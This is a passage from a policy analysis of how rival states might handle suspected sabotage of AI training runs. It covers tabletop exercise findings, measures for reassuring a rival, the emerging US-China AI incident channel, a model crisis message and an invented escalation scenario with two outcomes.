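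Players in a set of cyber exercises also held back because they were unsure who the culprit was, according to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). In the scenarios involving China and Russia, they wanted to punish the attacker without starting a war, but did not know whom to punish. One described the need to "hurry up and wait". *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with German, Dutch and French officials in which international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. Governments also depended on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them.

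Schneider found a similar pattern in older war games, which the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. Players hesitated to use cyberattacks before conventional fighting had begun and rarely answered a cyberattack with force.

Exercises like these are useful for finding gaps in a plan, such as a missing contact or a decision that nobody has the authority to take. When different designers and players keep running into the same gap, it is probably real. The exercises are much less useful for estimating how likely a war is. If four runs of a game all end without war, the chance of war in that game could still be as high as 53%, because at that rate four peaceful runs in a row would happen about one time in twenty. It would take about 30 peaceful runs to bring that limit below 10%.

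Running these exercises more times would not solve every problem. Players know that nobody will die, and the designers decide what the intelligence reports contain. RAND's exercises simulate an American meeting, so they reveal more about what Washington might want than about how Beijing would respond. The AI agent in CSIS's Red Kraken may have followed Chinese doctrine more closely than frightened Chinese leaders would.

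### Reassuring a frightened attacker

If B attacked because it feared A's next model, an agreement to stop may last only until A's next training run. In the earlier example, B would lose 5,000 units in a disaster, and sabotage cut the chance of one by a quarter. An expected punishment of 40 units would then deter B only if its estimate of the chance of disaster without sabotage fell from the initial 20% to below 3.2%.

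Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could reduce such fears. By restraint they mean deciding not to threaten other states' survival even with AI powerful enough to do it. They point out that a rival may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain that advantage, and whether it would use it to destroy the rival's independence.

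B's estimate of the total risk is the product of three chances. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 40% chance that A will then get it, and is certain that A would use it. The total is then 20%, as in the example. To bring it below 3.2%, A has to persuade B that the chance of A using its advantage is below 16%. If B put the first two chances at 25% and 20%, A would only have to persuade B that the third is below 64%. Patell and Guest therefore find restraint much more promising when rivals are uncertain, as they probably are. The reassurance also need not last forever, because B may expect to catch up.

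A promise of restraint is still hard to believe. A penalty that would hurt a state today may seem trivial to one that dominates the world, and leaders who are sincere now may change their minds or lose office.

Spending money can prove a state's willingness to fight, but it does not solve this problem. Suppose a preventive war would cost A 300 units, and that an aggressive A would gain 1,000 from dominating B while a restrained A would gain nothing. A restrained A would pay up to 300 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 1,300, because it would also keep its chance to dominate. An aggressive A would therefore pay any amount that a restrained A would, so B learns nothing from the payment. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but in this example it would have to be at least 1,000 units. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a penalty, since A's voters may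 not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival.

Patell and Guest assess several measures the United States could take.

| Measure | What it would contribute | Why a rival might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Some evidence of current aims, and a place to negotiate stronger promises | Promises cost nothing to make |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | A public standard for American AI | Models do not reliably follow such documents, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training |
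| Chips that block certain capabilities | A technical limit on the most threatening AI | The technology may take several years, and general research could still produce new weapons |
| Cautious appointments, strict rules on government use of AI, more power for Congress | Makes a surprise attack slower and politically more expensive | Officials change, and a law about long wars could miss a quick strike |
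| Escrow: placing valuable assets under a third party's control | A material loss if the United States breaks its word | The loss may look small to a dominant state, which might also seize the assets back |
| Active shields: weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Makes a first strike difficult | A rival would have to check the weapons and be sure that there were no others |
| Automatic degradation: important assets lock if their owner strikes first | A penalty that leaders could not easily waive | False evidence could trigger it, and the owner could build replacements |

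They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. They regard escrow, active shields and automatic degradation as speculative and politically unlikely. Their most practical version of escrow is for the United States to keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked. This would be a problem for a government that also worried about theft of its model weights, since every site that runs a model needs a copy of the weights.

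Mazarr's RAND essay on stability proposes a simpler approach than MAIM's threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and Washington would make this official doctrine. They could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. He adds better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a more resilient society, so that neither country would be ruined if the other broke its word.

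His argument depends on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, so that neither country can gain total dominance at any single moment. If he is wrong, a pledge not to interfere would be hardest to keep just when it mattered most. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps instead argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is the main source of miscalculation, and that faster development could therefore be stabilising. Faster development may reduce the time for mistakes, but it would also leave B less time to be reassured.

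Offering assurances after an attack may also lead C to conclude that sabotage wins concessions. A can reduce this risk by keeping its sanctions for the corrupted run in place and making the same promises to every state, including those that never attacked it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun setting up a way to discuss AI emergencies. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings before Shenzhen produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

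On 20 September, shortly before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Keeping the two issues separate was sensible because a channel that closes whenever the two countries quarrel over chips would be of little use in a crisis. Within a week both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a bilateral channel for incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

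In November Bessent still described the channel as something the governments were setting up. He said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had not yet settled the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working.

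The other results are also loose. CNA reports that Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan on strategic stability. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included their understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions. They expect to meet again in Miami later in December.

It is unclear from the public descriptions whether sabotage or the theft of weights would count as an incident. The governments may have been thinking of rogue AI agents, and it is easier to warn a rival about an accident than to ask whether it has attacked. Even if the line works, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

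### What a message should contain

The United States has used an emergency link to complain about hacking before. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for serious cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election.

A first message after a suspected attack has a narrower purpose, which is to find out what happened before either side does something it cannot take back. It should contain:

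- what happened, with times and effects that the other government can check
- what the sender does not yet know
- one request that the other government could meet within hours
- what the sender's armed forces are doing
- the name of someone who can speak for the sender, and the time of the next contact

Suppose the cooling fails at A's main training site. A could send B this message:

> At 02:10 our time the cooling stopped at our northern training site. Nobody was hurt. We do not know the cause and are accusing no one. Please tell us whether any of your agencies, or any AI system they run, has had access to the site's controls, and stop any such activity now. Our forces remain at normal readiness. We will contact you again at 14:00 and will say nothing publicly about the cause before then.

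The question about AI systems lets B admit an accident. The message contains no threat, because a threat might reasonably lead B to prepare for an attack. It also leaves out how A monitors its networks. Once A has evidence against B, it can send a later message stating its accusation, how confident it is and what would end the matter. The two governments should agree beforehand on a code that proves a message is genuine, since AI can now imitate a minister's voice.

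### Two endings to the invented case

Suppose B did corrupt A's training run because it feared A's next model. On day 30 A imposes its sanctions and restricts chip sales. It says the sanctions will end after six months without another intrusion by the organisations it has named. It also proposes that both states promise to leave training sites and their power and cooling alone. B denies everything and stops selling A a mineral that A's chip factories use. On day 44 the cooling at a training site fails.

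The cooling failure can be more likely an accident than an attack, even though the timing makes B look guilty. Suppose the site's cooling breaks down by accident about twice a year, which gives an 8% chance of an accident in any fortnight. If A thinks there was a 3% chance that B would attack the cooling in that fortnight, the failure is more than twice as likely to be an accident.

| Time | The exchange ends | The exchange grows |
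|---|---|---|
| Day 44, first hours | A sends the message and tells its ministers not to speculate | An official tells reporters that B has struck again |
| Day 44, evening | B replies that it knows of no operation, names a contact and leaves its forces where they are | B expects a strike, disperses its aircraft and moves its leaders to shelters |
| Day 46 | A's engineers find a faulty pump controller, and A tells B | A takes B's dispersal for preparation for war and cuts the power to B's largest training site. Its engineers find the faulty controller that night |
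| Day 60 | Through a neutral country, B accepts the promise on training sites without admitting anything, and resumes mineral sales | B's drones destroy the transformer outside A's site |
| Day 210 | A finds no new intrusion, says it has achieved its aim and lifts the sanctions | Each government says it will stop when the other does |

Even in the successful sequence, A never learns whether its weights left the network. It can keep the chip restrictions until its next model makes any stolen copy less valuable, and explain that timetable to B. B gets relief from the sanctions and a promise about its own sites, and does not have to confess publicly. That may be enough for a government that attacked out of fear, but one that attacked to steal the weights would probably try again.

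The two sequences diverge in the first hours of day 44, when A either asks B what happened or accuses it in public. A has the same evidence in both cases. If B had attacked the cooling, asking first would have delayed A by about half a day, and A could still have chosen any response that evening. But A can ask only if it already has a channel, someone in B is ready to answer it, and A's officials know that nobody may name a culprit before the reply arrives.
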